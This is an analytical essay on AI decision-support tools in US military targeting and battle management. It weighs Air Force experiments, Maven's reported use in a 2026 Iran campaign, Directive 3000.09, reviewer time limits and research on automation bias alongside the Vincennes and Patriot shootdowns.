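DASH 2 produced the most solutions. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, which would take a battle manager 50 minutes to read at ten seconds each. The crews worked from ranked lists, often with reasons attached, so the quality of the first few suggestions mattered far more than the total number.

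Officials also gave different figures for the speed. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines had made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a senior member of his team, said that software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the software finished 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and gave a 400-fold difference. The officials may have been timing different things, and none of the three figures includes the time needed to check the plans.

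General Claude was much less enthusiastic about the quality of the machine-made plans, which he said "weren't necessarily completely viable." He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports. An error like this is easy to miss because the weapon, aircraft and target may all look right, and only someone who knows the sensor's limits will notice it. The general concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

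His remarks don't contradict the official finding that the software made about as many errors as people did, because people also make many. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised that above 90%. If a tool generates 6,000 solutions in an hour and 30% are invalid, it has produced 1,800 bad ones. Few of those would do any harm if the software ranked them at the bottom, but software that ignores the weather won't give a lower rank to a plan that fails because of it.

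General Claude blamed the short schedule and expected a longer coding effort to produce more viable plans. The Air Force was also partly at fault. The software had to be given weather data, which a person would think to check without being told. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the events, said that some experiments had produced inaccurate decisions because the organizers had not supplied that data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025).

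### What the 97% figure can show

DASH 3 produced the most favorable result. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, against 48% for the human crews, and the organizers saw no hallucinations, the invented statements that language models sometimes produce. However, these figures compare the best tool with typical human performance, and the official account gives no scores for the other tools or the best human crew.

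Ohlund described several other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The crews worked with unclassified approximations of the equipment data they normally use. Both the crews and the software received about 20 pages of material beforehand, but only the software retained all of it.

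Programmers at the company behind the 97% tool had also put all the data into a common format beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the algorithm could use. In a war, new information would arrive in inconsistent formats, and either people would have to do this work quickly or the software would have to do it alone.

The experiment did not fully test the weakness that General Claude described. The simulation could not properly model weather, so people announced some of its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could score well in the experiment and still choose the wrong sensor on a cloudy day.

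Even so, staffs in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and being able to recall 20 pages of missile statistics is useful. DASH 3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can draft plans faster and with fewer mistakes than a tired crew working outside its specialty, but poor evidence about how it would compare with an experienced crew using its own systems. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces could carry out.

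A commander would also want to know how well people and software plan together. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point. If a crew spent five minutes checking and finishing a draft that took one minute to generate, the job would take six minutes instead of 19. That is about three times as fast, a large gain but well short of the headline comparison. If ten plans each have an independent 97% chance of being viable, there is a 26% chance that at least one is not.

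DASH 1 came closer to measuring how crews and software perform together. Crews first worked through a scenario without the software, then a similar one with it. They decided seven times faster on average with the software, but practice may account for some of the improvement because they always used it second. A fairer design would have given half the crews the software first.

### The 2026 experiments

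In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tools in an event called MASH. One program identified what crews could do about a target, another matched weapons to it and a third built the supporting plan. Different companies wrote the programs, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Getting rival companies' programs to work together was an achievement, given how much trouble the Army had with two versions of its own command system.

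Captain Adam Sochia estimated that, after a week of practice, his team could do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. Ohlund said that early trends resembled the previous results but that the analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

Connecting tools also allows their errors to build up. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes in between, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. If each is right 97% of the time, all three will be right about 91% of the time. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle network programs, recommended starting with narrow uses in which officers still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with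 Limitations of AI*. Officers would find it harder to check a chain of three programs this way unless they could inspect the result of each step.

The Air Force held another DASH in July. Its scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crews were working. This was sensible, because a plan can become unlawful or forbidden after the software has proposed it. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organizers' real-time measurements let companies and crews see how each trial had gone. Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Evaluators will find it harder to score plans for such problems as simply viable or not, because two competent officers may disagree about which risk to take.

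## Whether deciding faster wins wars

The Pentagon is buying these tools in the belief that faster decisions win wars. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has said that a system able to cut the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, according to Pigman's *AI at war* (2026). The argument has four premises:

1. AI makes the decision cycle faster.
2. The faster side gains an advantage that helps it win.
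3. The advantage survives jamming, losses and shortages.
4. Rivals are speeding up too, so a country that holds back will lose.

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest test so far. American and Israeli forces began bombing on February 28, and the American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days. The campaign is good evidence that a military can now strike many targets quickly, but it does little to show that doing so wins a war.

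### Does AI make the cycle faster?

The public figures come from exercises, official statements, projections and wartime counts. Most of them measure throughput, not the time that one decision takes.

| Figure | Kind of evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a 2003 cell with more than 2,000 | Exercises | Labor |
| Central Command can identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours | Official statement | Throughput |
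| XVIII Airborne Corps processes 55 targets a day | Unit's report from a real operation | Throughput |
| The same corps could process 5,000 a day | Projection | Throughput |
| Targeting takes seconds instead of days | Official statement | Latency |
| US forces strike over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, then 300 to 500 a day | Wartime counts | Throughput |

The comparison with 2003 comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system. The 2003 cell was fighting a real war, while the corps was firing at practice targets. Part of the gain comes from better access to data, because without Maven the Army's fire-support staffs had no easy way to get satellite images. Nobody has published a test that separates the effect of better data access from that of AI.

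Central Command told GAO that its tenfold gain came from data-sharing and processing methods tested in a Pentagon experiment. A tenfold rise could mean going from 5 targets to 50 or from 100 to 1,000. The corps' hope of 5,000 targets a day is about 90 times what it had managed. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that during the war in Ukraine, the corps passed the Ukrainians 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its best day.

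CSIS gives similar multiples. It describes the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven, and cites an unnamed official who credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. These may be separate measurements or one repeated estimate, in which case the repetition adds no evidence.

The tenfold figure for Iran is also hard to reconcile with the commander's description of the operation. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the software can't have multiplied what they could strike by ten. It may instead have multiplied the number of targets that a given staff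 could prepare.

Officials gave running totals during the campaign that allow a rough calculation of its pace. The total passed 2,000 after four days and, according to DefenseScoop, 5,500 by March 11. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, put the final figure at about 13,000 in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
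| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next three days | About 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5 to 12 | About 3,500 | 440 |
| Days 13 to 38 | About 7,500 | 290 |

The first day was exceptional, probably because planners had prepared its targets in advance. The number of strikes per day never came close to 1,000 again, although the military's use of AI kept growing. The highest daily volume of text that Maven's language models handled rose by 4,425%, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. If AI had been the main limit on the number of strikes, strikes should have increased too.

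Israel's bombing of Gaza in 2023 reached a similar pace. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calculated that Israel struck about 478 targets a day in the first 23 days. Israel also used AI there, so the comparison doesn't show what a campaign without it would look like. Gaza is also close to Israel's air bases, and short flights let each aircraft fly more missions. The target counts are uncertain too. Boot (2026), in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, writes that American and Israeli forces together struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, whereas Stanley gives that number for American forces alone. It is also unclear what counts as one target, since an air base could count as one or twenty.

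The claims about how long targeting takes are even vaguer. Stanley said that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that coordinating targeting across Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks. Both claims may be true if they describe different processes, but he did not say where either process starts or ends. Former commanders told Task & Purpose that AI was mostly speeding up the analysis of when and where to strike.

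Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". She added that Central Command credits AI with speeding up its work. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how well Maven had performed.

Defenders can fairly answer that all the figures point in the same direction, and that no one who has used the system seems to want the old one back. The premise is probably true for gathering data and preparing targets, but the size of the gain and AI's share of it remain unknown.

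### Does the faster side gain an advantage?

The usual historical examples supporting this premise are Boyd's fighter pilots and the British in the Falklands, and in some fights the benefit of speed is easy to see. Suppose mobile missile launchers drive away between 10 and 30 minutes after firing, with their departures spread evenly over that period. A kill chain that takes 40 minutes catches none of them, one that takes 20 minutes catches half, and one that takes 10 minutes catches them all. Cutting the time from 10 minutes to one gains nothing. Against a missile factory, which doesn't move, even cutting it from 40 minutes to 20 hardly matters.

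Striking more targets each day can also save lives on the faster side, because enemy launchers that are destroyed sooner fire fewer missiles. Suppose a country has 100 launchers that each fire one missile a day, and its enemy destroys 20% of the surviving launchers every night. The launchers will fire about 500 missiles before they are all destroyed. If better targeting raises the nightly losses to 40%, they will fire about 250.

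CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* reports that Iran's attacks fell by 90% within a week because of American and Israeli bombing and other efforts to suppress them. US officials valued the ability to strike again before Iran could rebuild. Maven can process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

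But the attacks didn't stop. After three weeks, launches had risen slightly from their lowest point, and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* described a "lingering launch capacity". The example above can produce the same pattern if the country repairs or digs out five launchers a day. The number of launchers then settles at about 25 if it loses 20% a night, and at 12 or 13 if it loses 40%, so faster targeting halves the number left but doesn't eliminate them. Iran may also have been saving missiles for later, which would make the bombing look more effective than it was.

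Months later, in November, US intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* reports that Western intelligence assessments suggested Iran had also kept key weapons factories.

The political results were worse. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) argues that instead of fighting the war its enemies had planned, Iran set out to survive, strike the Gulf states and close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Since 2005 it had been preparing a "mosaic defense", which spreads command among many local leaders so that forces keep fighting after the top leaders die. Iran kept fighting after Israel killed the supreme leader and more than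 250 others. By July, after a June agreement meant to end the war, Iran was charging ships tolls to use the strait.

Iran's local commanders did not have to wait for orders from a headquarters under attack, so disrupting decisions at the top achieved less. This counts against the theory that deciding faster paralyzes an enemy. The Pentagon's strategy also relies on American units acting without new orders when they lose contact.

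Shuker and Milburn also cite two officials familiar with the early planning, who said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait and could probably have prevented the closure by stationing ships there first. The decision not to do so may have been the most important of the war. The administration made it before the bombing started, and a slow kill chain did not cause the mistake.

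Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* quotes Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who saw "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. On the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Jon Bateman compares the target totals with the body counts that the Pentagon also mistook for progress in earlier wars. A system that produces targets quickly may make this mistake more tempting because it provides an impressive number every day.

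Other assessments are more favorable. Long War Journal's *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) found that American forces had degraded Iran's core military capabilities but had not fully achieved some of their stated objectives. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues that Iran did not win and that the allies should now consolidate their gains and keep Iran weaker than it was in 2023. But by September, US intelligence believed Iran was determined to continue the war and was weighing a major escalation, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

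Defenders of faster targeting can reply that software should not be blamed for a bad war plan, and that a slower campaign would have left Iran with more missiles to fire and the same control over the strait. This is a good reply, but it supports only the smaller claim that speed is one useful military asset among several, like fuel and air cover. It does not show that the faster side wins.

The better case for deciding faster is Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, has described using swarms of autonomous and other systems to hold off a Chinese invasion for a month while American forces arrive and diplomats work. Here the military task and the political aim are nearly the same, since an invasion fails if enough of its ships sink before they land. Those ships would be within reach for only a limited time, so a quick kill chain could matter a great deal. However, Manson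 reports that target-recognition software intended for drones in such a war arrived late, was hard to install on different drones and only sometimes recognized a Chinese destroyer.

### Does the gain survive losses and shortages?

The number of strikes in a day is limited by how many targets staff approve, how many weapons are available and how many aircraft and launchers can deliver. Speeding up one step therefore helps only until another becomes the limit. According to GZERO Media (2026), language models raised the number of targets that Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. American forces struck an average of about 340 a day, or 7% of the higher figure. Some gap is normal because staff also use the system to reject targets, but one this wide suggests that processing targets is no longer the limit.

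The supply of weapons may be one limit on the pace of strikes. Stanley said in a sworn court declaration that the first 2,000 targets had taken 2,000 munitions. At one munition per target, striking 5,000 targets a day for 38 days would take 190,000. By Boot's count, the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles during the war, which would have lasted about four hours at 5,000 a day. American forces soon switched mainly to cheaper, short-range munitions, which CSIS says greatly lowered the daily cost. They could use these because Iran's air defenses were in ruins and aircraft could fly close to their targets, which they could not count on against China.

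Defensive missiles are scarcer. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* estimates that the United States had 534 interceptors of one type before an earlier war with Iran in June 2025, and reportedly used more than 150 of them in its twelve days. New deliveries were due to resume by April 2027. The missiles are also expensive. Stanley told Congress that firing a multimillion-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone is "a losing equation". A $2 million missile costs 100 times as much as the drone, and software that fires it sooner doesn't narrow that gap.

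A quick targeting system also needs sensors that survive, because the software has less to analyze when fewer drones are overhead. HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury* reports that the Air Force lost 24 MQ-9 Reaper drones in the campaign, each costing $16 million to $34 million. The Reaper fleet once numbered about 180.

AI helped protect aircraft here, a benefit that strike counts don't measure. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that his staff had built an AI tool to warn Reapers and crewed aircraft about Iranian threats. He said it had "saved a lot of aircraft", as Seck reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Warnings that used to take hours arrived in time to be useful. Conley's claim is hard to check, because nobody knows how many aircraft Iran would otherwise have shot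 down, but a few minutes plainly matter when warning an aircraft of a threat.

Computing power is a newer constraint. Stanley said at a conference in May that his biggest fear had shifted from the adversary to whether the Pentagon could keep up with its own users' demand for computing. An enemy can also attack the supply. Early in the war, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Pentagon plans to spread its computing across large national centers, smaller regional ones and portable units that can work without a connection. The portable units are limited to one megawatt, compared with 100 or more for a national center, so a force that has to rely on them will have much less computing power.

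How fast people can work also remains a limit. Defense One argues that Maven now produces targets faster than staff can check them, a problem that affects civilians as well as speed.

Defenders reasonably respond that weapon shortages make good software more important. A commander with 100 long-range missiles needs to find the best 100 targets and avoid wasting any on decoys. CSET also argues that decision-support tools could speed up ammunition resupply with fewer staff. That would get shells to the right guns sooner, but it would not produce more of them. Both points are about using AI to make better choices, and a commander short of missiles could spend a few extra minutes deciding how to use each one.

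The war provides little evidence of how well an American network copes with jamming, because Iran is a much weaker opponent than China in electronic warfare. The best public evidence still comes from the Army's exercises.

### Do rivals leave no choice?

General Christopher Donahue, who expanded the use of Maven in support of Ukraine, told Manson that America's enemies will make the choice for it, Kraus reports. China is the rival Manson's book discusses most often.

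China's counterpart to CJADC2 is "multi-domain precision warfare". *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) describes it as either a Chinese version of the American concept or a countermeasure to it. According to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, it relies on linked command, communications, computing, intelligence and surveillance systems to coordinate firepower quickly and expose an opponent's weaknesses. The Chinese military has long wanted to dominate networks and bombard targets from many scattered locations.

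The American and Chinese concepts both connect sensors to weapons across domains, but the Chinese one, at least as the Pentagon describes it, puts more emphasis on finding weak points in the enemy's system. If American forces come to depend on a few data centers and links, those will be obvious targets. China's plans may therefore be a better reason to build a network that keeps working when damaged than to build a faster one.

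This account comes from an organization that asks Congress for money to meet the threat it describes. China's doctrine may also describe abilities its military does not yet have, a problem the Pentagon knows from its own experience. Outsiders know little about how well China's version works. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI in war, the official replied that it is very difficult to know what is in an enemy's mind.

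Comparing only government spending on AI makes the United States look far behind China, because private companies do most of the building in the United States. Stanley told Congress that experts put the Chinese state's investment in energy and computing for AI at $150 billion to $300 billion over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal spending. But the same statement says that American companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

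Even if China is moving as fast as the Pentagon fears, the United States would not necessarily lose by showing restraint. Iran was slower than the United States by almost any measure and still had a hold over the Strait of Hormuz when the fighting ended. A slower side can disperse its forces, hide them, use decoys, attack the faster side's network or move the contest to something targeting software can't affect.

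A military can also exercise restraint while using AI, by using part of the time that software saves for more analysis. A rival's speed might force it to give up this extra time for checking, depending on who sets the deadline. The enemy sets it when a missile is minutes from a ship, and a crew that decides too slowly will be hit. Planners considering whether to bomb a building that has stood in the same place for years usually set their own deadline.

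Defenders of faster decisions would argue that speed would matter much more often in a war with China. Manson says that Pentagon officials expect both sides in such a war to use AI at speeds faster than people can think. If both sides halved their reaction times, neither would gain an advantage, but if only one did, the other would fall behind. This is the best argument for keeping up, and it holds for missile defense and for hunting mobile launchers. It also means that much of the money would keep the United States even with China rather than help it win, and both sides would have less time to notice a mistake.

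## Human judgment and what speed does to it

Officials describing AI-assisted targeting usually add that a person makes the final decision. How well this protects against mistakes depends on what the person knows, how long they have and whether they can realistically refuse. People were involved in three of the best-known mistaken attacks. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread accurate radar data and shot down an airliner. In 2003 US Army Patriot missile crews trusted software that had mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles. On February 28, 2026, missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, that US military records reportedly still listed as a Revolutionary Guard site.

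### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a person's role by where the person is relative to a "loop", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. A person is in the loop if the machine can't attack until they approve, and on the loop if it will attack unless they stop it. A person is out of the loop if the machine attacks without anyone having a chance to intervene. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses its own terms, which only roughly match these.

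| Person's position | If the person does nothing | Nearest term in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No attack | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Out of the loop | The attack goes ahead, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous weapon system without a supervising operator |

The match is rough because the directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. Just Security warns that writers routinely confuse the categories.

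An officer's position in or on the loop is also a poor guide to the quality of the decision. An officer in the loop who approves 100 strikes without reading the evidence may exercise much less judgment than an officer on the loop who spends a day setting strict limits for a ship's missile defenses and then watches them work.

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want a higher standard, "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 popularized the phrase in 2013, but governments have never agreed on a definition. The phrase usually means that a person understands the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to foresee what an attack will do, has time to decide and can be held responsible for the result. A growing number of states want international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2026, American and Russian opposition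 raised doubts about whether countries would agree on rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats argued in 2018 that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. This argument is reasonable for a ship under missile attack, whose crew may not have time to approve each shot. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so the Pentagon's own reviewers decide how much the standard constrains commanders.

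### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012. The latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect that January. It doesn't define "appropriate", but it does require some of the conditions for human judgment. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

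Three senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three has to approve them again before forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The second exemption fits the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, the systems involved in the disasters of 1988 and 2003.

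The directive does not ban any particular weapon. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but considered the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Outsiders have trouble judging how well the process works because the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop.

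On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. Almost three weeks after the September 3 deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still treated the existing senior review as a current requirement, which suggests that no public replacement had appeared.

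Wood and Hamilton also describe how speed affects the review of the software. Militaries have good reason to retrain a model on fresh data from a war, but even a small change in the data can alter the model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review can start during development.

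### Why software that recommends falls partly outside the rules

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A program like Maven does not fire weapons, so the Pentagon can treat it as a planning tool that the directive does not cover.

The text is less clear than that exclusion suggests. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank selected targets. If Maven counted as part of such a weapon, the rules on testing, understandable controls and human judgment would apply, but the senior officials still wouldn't have to review it because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. Either way, software can propose the targets for an entire air campaign without the review that a new autonomous drone would need.

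CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this reading is wrong about where autonomy lies, because command software connected to drones may soon meet the directive's own test for an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to include such software explicitly. That change would cover a program that can launch an attack by itself, but it would not clearly cover one that waits for an officer to click "approve", even if the officer approves everything.

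A House bill would go further by extending the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change". Other rules already govern the use of software that makes recommendations. The law of war applies to every strike, however the staff found the target, and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These duties fall on the people using the software, who may have only a few minutes to fulfill them.

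### How much time a reviewer has

Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A simple calculation illustrates the problem, though it does not describe any real operation.

If 20 reviewers are on duty at all hours, together they have 28,800 person-minutes a day (20 reviewers × 1,440 minutes) to divide among that day's targets.

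| Targets per day | Person-minutes per target | Minutes per target if two people check each one together |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

These figures overstate the time available for each target because they leave no time for meals, meetings or shift handovers. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The cell would need 100 reviewers on duty, or 300 in all, to give each of 5,000 targets the same 28.8 minutes.

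Speeding up reviews can increase mistaken approvals because reviewers handle more targets and catch a smaller share of the mistakes. Suppose 1% of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes when they have 29 minutes but only 40% when they have six. They would approve two of the 10 wrong targets in a batch of 1,000 at the slower pace, and 30 of the 50 wrong targets in a batch of 5,000 at the faster one. Five times as many targets would lead to 15 times as many mistaken approvals. The catch rates are invented, but mistaken approvals would still grow faster than the number of targets whenever reviewers miss a larger share of mistakes as their time shrinks.

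### What a reviewer has to be able to do

An approval involves judgment only if the reviewer could have noticed a serious mistake and stopped the attack. The reviewer therefore needs to see the evidence behind a recommendation, including how old it is. A screen that shows "barracks, 95%" gives them nothing to question. If it also shows that nobody has checked the label for nine years, they have a reason to ask for a new photograph.

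People who review the software's targets and plans need a source of information that doesn't depend on the software's own data. If they check a target against the database that produced it, the two will agree even if the database is wrong. Reviewers also need enough expertise to recognize an unsuitable plan, like the Air Force officers who noticed that infrared-guided weapons had been assigned for use in cloudy skies.

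Rejecting a recommendation has to be practical too. If approving takes one click while rejecting requires a written explanation and a call to a senior officer, tired staff will approve more. A commander who judges a team by its daily number of targets also pushes them to approve more.

Commanders could test how well reviewers catch errors by planting known mistakes among the targets in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers find. The share of targets that reviewers normally reject is harder to interpret, because a rate of 1% could mean either that the software is excellent or that the reviewers aren't checking the targets.

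### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Horowitz, the official behind the 2023 revision, has also studied it as a political scientist. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), he and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers offered advice from a human analyst or an AI and varied how competent the adviser sounded. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

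The result suggests that a short AI course could make some reviewers more trusting at first. It does not establish this, because the researchers measured people's knowledge of AI and could not assign it at random. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes feel more real. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a series of images, had to remember which ones showed enemies and which showed civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions. The images appeared so quickly that participants had good reason to doubt their memory, but accepting random advice lowered their accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, the same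 as guessing.

Trained professionals can still be misled by wrong AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups that diagnosed the same six written cases with help from a language model. All the doctors had completed training in using AI. One group received correct advice throughout and scored 84.9%, while the other received deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3%. Medicine differs from targeting in many ways, but the doctors were trained people working in their own field, so the study is more relevant to military analysts than most surveys of the public.

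*Bias in the Loop*, a larger 2025 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, gave 2,784 people an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people skeptical of AI found errors more reliably. Military reviewers have stronger motives than paid participants, but rejecting a target also makes extra work for them.

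### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles to defend against air attack. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used.

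The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Investigators called the crew's error "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and so interpreted what they saw and heard as part of one.

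This was the opposite of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to trust the machine. But the system's design probably contributed to the error. The large displays did not show the aircraft's altitude, so someone had to read changing numbers from a small screen and work out the trend. According to later analyses, Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that really was descending. An officer who asked about the old number could have received data on that other aircraft.

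The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby with less advanced equipment, concluded that the aircraft was not a threat. Having more data did not help the Vincennes crew under that pressure, but a display that simply read "climbing" might have.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On March 23, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base with two crew on board. The Patriot's software had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed to recognize it.

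The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery contacted headquarters through another battery's radio. The crew had trained to recognize general threats but had less practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and waiting would have seemed very dangerous.

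On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the first version of Directive 3000.09, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a false ballistic missile track. Headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers but did not intend it to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed it to fire.

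The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong.

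John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of CSET, compares Patriot with Aegis to examine how organizations encourage or prevent such trust. Both systems can detect, track and attack incoming threats at several levels of automation. The Navy taught crews to treat Aegis as a tool whose settings reflected the captain's decisions, and expected them to stay closely involved. The Army relied more on the automatic mode and gave operators less reason to question it.

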